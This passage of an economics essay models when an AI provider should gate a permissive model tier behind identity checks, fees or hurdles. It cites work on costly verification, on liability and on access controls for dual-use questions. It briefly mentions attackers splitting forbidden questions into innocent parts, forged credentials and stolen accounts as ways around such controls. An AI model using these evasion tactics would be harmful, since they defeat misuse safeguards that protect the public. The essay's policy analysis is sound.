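| Free, passes 95% and 10% | 165 | 12,915 |
| Free, passes 90% and 5% | 232 | 24,390 |
| Free, passes 80% and 30% | 476 | 3,690 |

As the identity check gets more expensive, the range in which the seller would use it shrinks from both ends. At 67.50 per applicant the range disappears, and the seller goes straight from relying on price to withdrawing the tier.

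The number of misuse-minded users who can afford the tier matters even more. If the 60 poorer ones came to value fewer safeguards at 95, they would buy both features too. With the original free check, the seller would then start checking when h reaches 95 and withdraw the tier when h reaches 482. A check of fixed accuracy lets in more misuse-minded users when more of them apply, so a provider whose model becomes useful to ordinary criminals might have to improve its checks to keep selling to professionals.

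### Whom to check

Checking costs money, so it makes sense to check only people who would gain from lying. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) made this point about lending. An investor can see how well a project did only by paying for an inspection. If inspections cannot be random, the best contract is an ordinary loan, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the investor inspects only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay it.

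Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman found something similar in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2014), where several people want one item and nobody pays for it. The best rule names a favoured applicant, who gets the item unchecked unless someone else's claim exceeds a threshold. In that case, the seller checks the claim that is strongest after allowing for the cost of checking, and the person who made it gets the item if it is true.

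In the invented market, only the 32 people who want the permissive tier have anything to gain by lying. Each identity check costs 10, so checking those people costs 320. Checking all 1,000 users would cost 10,000, about four times what the tier earns.

A seller that checks identity can also charge an application fee. Suppose it charges 18 to apply and another 70 on approval. An approved professional pays 70 for features worth 90, and a 90% chance of that gain of 20 is worth 18, which just covers the fee. A well-funded user who intends misuse would gain 140 from approval, but a 10% chance of that is worth only 14, so applying isn't worthwhile. The seller earns 10,430 however large h is and never has to withdraw the tier.

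This works only if applicants can't tell in advance whether they will pass. Suppose one in ten users who intend misuse has forged papers that always pass. Those users will apply, because they pay 88 for features worth 210. Professionals who would fail may also know that they lack the right papers, and if so they won't apply. When applicants know the outcome, the fee is just part of the price, and the thresholds in the tables are a better guide.

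### Hurdles that nobody needs to check

A burdensome application can screen people even if nobody reads it. In *Costly Multidimensional Screening*, Yang (2021) asks when a seller should add a wasteful hurdle to its prices, and gives an example based on an insurer that puts its office at the top of several flights of stairs. Half of the potential customers are low-risk, value a policy at 2 and cost nothing to serve. The other half are high-risk, value it at 3 and cost 4 to serve. At a price of 2, everyone buys and the insurer breaks even. If the climb makes buying worth 1 less to high-risk customers and doesn't bother low-risk customers, high-risk customers no longer gain by buying, and profit per potential customer rises from 0 to 1.

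Yang's main theorem shows that a seller does best without a hurdle if the people who value the product more also tend to find the hurdle easier. But the theorem requires, roughly, that the buyers who value the product most be worth serving. In the insurance example, high-risk customers value the policy at 3, so the theorem applies if serving them costs at most 3. If serving them costs 4, even a hurdle that only low-risk customers mind can raise profit slightly. The well-funded misuse-minded users value both features at 210, so once h exceeds 210, the theorem no longer rules out hurdles for the permissive tier.

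A waiting list would still be a poor choice. To deter the two well-funded users at a price of 90, it would have to impose a burden of more than 120 on each of them, and professionals who disliked waiting as much would leave first. An identity check, by contrast, takes an honest tester a few minutes but exposes a criminal to arrest. Suppose the check is a burden of 5 to professionals and 130 to misuse-minded users. The seller has to cut the price to 85 to keep the professionals, but both misuse-minded users stay away. Profit is 10,550, which is more than the seller would earn using price alone if h is above 165. If the burden on misuse-minded users were only 50, however, they would still buy, and the seller would gain nothing from the check to make up for the lower price.

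Yang (2026), in *Screening Frontiers*, finds a similar pair of requirements for a government that combines taxes with ordeals to direct help to the poor. The ordeal must be harder for people who can earn more, and it must also make people respond more strongly to a small tax cut. If either requirement isn't met, taxes alone do better.

A seller can also use hurdles to make money from customers it is equally happy to serve. Suppose two buyers value a product at 10 and 20, and collecting coupons is a burden of 1 to the first and 12 to the second. A single price brings in at most 20. If the seller charges 9 with coupons and 20 without, the first buyer collects coupons, the second pays to avoid them, and revenue is 29. In *The Simple Economics of Optimal Bundling*, Yang (2023) works out when hurdles that bother high-value buyers more are profitable. Suppose the seller offered the right to skip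 the hurdle at the most profitable price. Under Yang's assumptions, the most profitable menu includes some hurdle exactly when fewer people would buy that right than would buy the seller's best-selling version on its own.

Coupons raise revenue because some customers pay full price rather than use them. A seller using identity checks to raise revenue would likewise charge more to customers who would rather not be checked. But at Anthropic, a tester who works alone cannot pay to skip the evidence required for Red Team Access, and approved customers pay the same token prices as everyone else, which makes sense if the company cares who its customers are.

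### Harm that the seller does not pay for

The thresholds depend on what misuse costs the seller, and victims may bear most of the harm. Suppose each buyer who intends misuse does 2,000 of harm and the seller pays for a tenth of it, so that h is 200. The seller then relies on price, because a check would reduce its revenue by 432 and its own misuse costs by only 360. But the check would also spare other people 3,240 of harm.

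If each buyer who intended misuse caused 20,000 in harm, h would be 2,000 and the seller would check identity. But a seller that had to pay for all the harm would withdraw the tier. A seller that doesn't pay for all the harm can therefore skip a check it should make, or sell with a check when it should not sell at all.

Checking identity prevents less harm if rejected offenders can use free models instead. If an offender could do 70% of the harm with a free model, the check in the first example would prevent only 1,080 of harm instead of 3,600. A seller that pays only for harm done with its own model benefits from turning offenders away, even if this helps no one else. It might therefore check too much, but only if it pays for a large share of the harm done with its model.

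Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, identifies another reason for a provider to underinvest in safety. In Tsoy's model, one AI provider serves several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice or insults someone, the agency's reputation suffers or it is fined. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce these accidents by collecting more data for safety training. The provider's work benefits every agency, but each agency bargains separately over its fee, so the provider receives only part of what the added safety is worth. It may therefore invest less than would maximise the industry's profits, even ignoring harm to outsiders. Competition, by contrast, generally leads the agencies to invest more than that.

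Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the law only moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, investment doesn't change, because the provider passes the cost on in higher fees. New liability increases investment when safety work can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business less profitable, and investment may fall.

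The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, and it has no offenders or identity checks. Still, its result on liability suggests how to design a useful penalty. If a provider has to pay more for each offender it serves, h rises and a check becomes worth more. But if it has to pay even for offenders no check could catch, it may withdraw the tier for everyone, including the professionals.

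### Objections to identity checks

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) makes the most detailed case for checking users. It starts from questions whose danger depends on who is asking, such as which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The provider would sort such material into categories and set an access requirement for each. In one illustration, basic biology is open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require proof of identity, and the question about surface proteins requires a biosafety certificate. An attacker who splits a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts would then also need real credentials.

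Wybitul argues that a check cannot hurt legitimate users if the provider applies it only to requests it would otherwise refuse, because they can ignore the check and be no worse off, or pass it and get an answer. In the invented market, whether this holds depends on h. Without a check, the seller would withdraw the permissive tier once h exceeded 1,440. When h is between 1,440 and 12,240, the check gives 27 professionals access they would not otherwise have. When h is between 240 and 1,440, it takes access away from three who would otherwise have bought it. Wybitul accepts that this second kind of check, on material that is now freely available, burdens honest users.

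**Checks burden people without recognised credentials.** The three rejected professionals are more likely than the others to be independent researchers, people at small firms, or people in countries that don't issue the right certificate, and every provider that relies on the same documents will reject the same people. Wybitul acknowledges the problem and suggests working with regional authorities and offering manual approval in the meantime. Manual approval could pay for itself. In the example, an average of 4.8 applicants are rejected, and reviewing them all again without error would recover 270 in sales, so the seller could spend up to about 56 on each review. If reviews cost more than that, the seller has no commercial reason to offer them, even if the rejected researchers' work is valuable to other people.

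Wybitul estimates that established services can verify someone's identity for less than $2, and that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of queries. Both figures understate the burden on the people checked. A virologist might trigger the check in most conversations, and the $2 covers only proof of identity, not evidence that someone is competent or well-intentioned. Wybitul expects the identity check mainly to deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators.

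That trail is also a privacy risk, because it links people's names to what they asked. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that protect users' identities. These measures can limit who sees the records, but some risk remains because investigators must be able to connect a request to a person.

**Approved accounts can be stolen or misused.** An identity check at sign-up can't reliably show who will be using the account six months later. If thieves stole 1% of the 27 approved professionals' accounts, they would add 0.27 misuse-minded users, more than the 0.2 who get past the check. The seller would then withdraw the tier at an h of about 5,200 instead of 12,240. The threshold at which checking begins would hardly change, because thieves can also steal accounts from a seller that doesn't check identity.

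This is a good argument against relying on a check alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan to limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users and uses, monitor what people do, and restrict those who often set off the monitors. Separate permissions for each field would also help, because someone who stole a penetration tester's account would not get a virologist's access.

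**Refusing everyone also harms defenders.** If nobody were given a permissive model, as people who distrust identity checks may prefer, attackers could still use free models and stolen accounts, while many defenders have to follow their employers' rules. Shah and colleagues also want AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by quickly patching vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, which requires somebody to have access to a capable model.

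A seller's profits understate this cost too. Suppose each professional's work with the permissive tier is worth 100 to people who pay nothing for it, such as the users of software that a tester has made safer. With that benefit counted, the tier with a check is worth keeping until each buyer who intends misuse does 25,740 of harm. A seller that paid for all the harm and received none of the benefit would withdraw it at 12,240. It would also start checking when the harm per buyer reached 240, although waiting until about 407 would be better for everyone except the offenders. A law that made providers pay for all misuse without rewarding them for the attacks their customers prevent could therefore leave some defenders without tools they should have.
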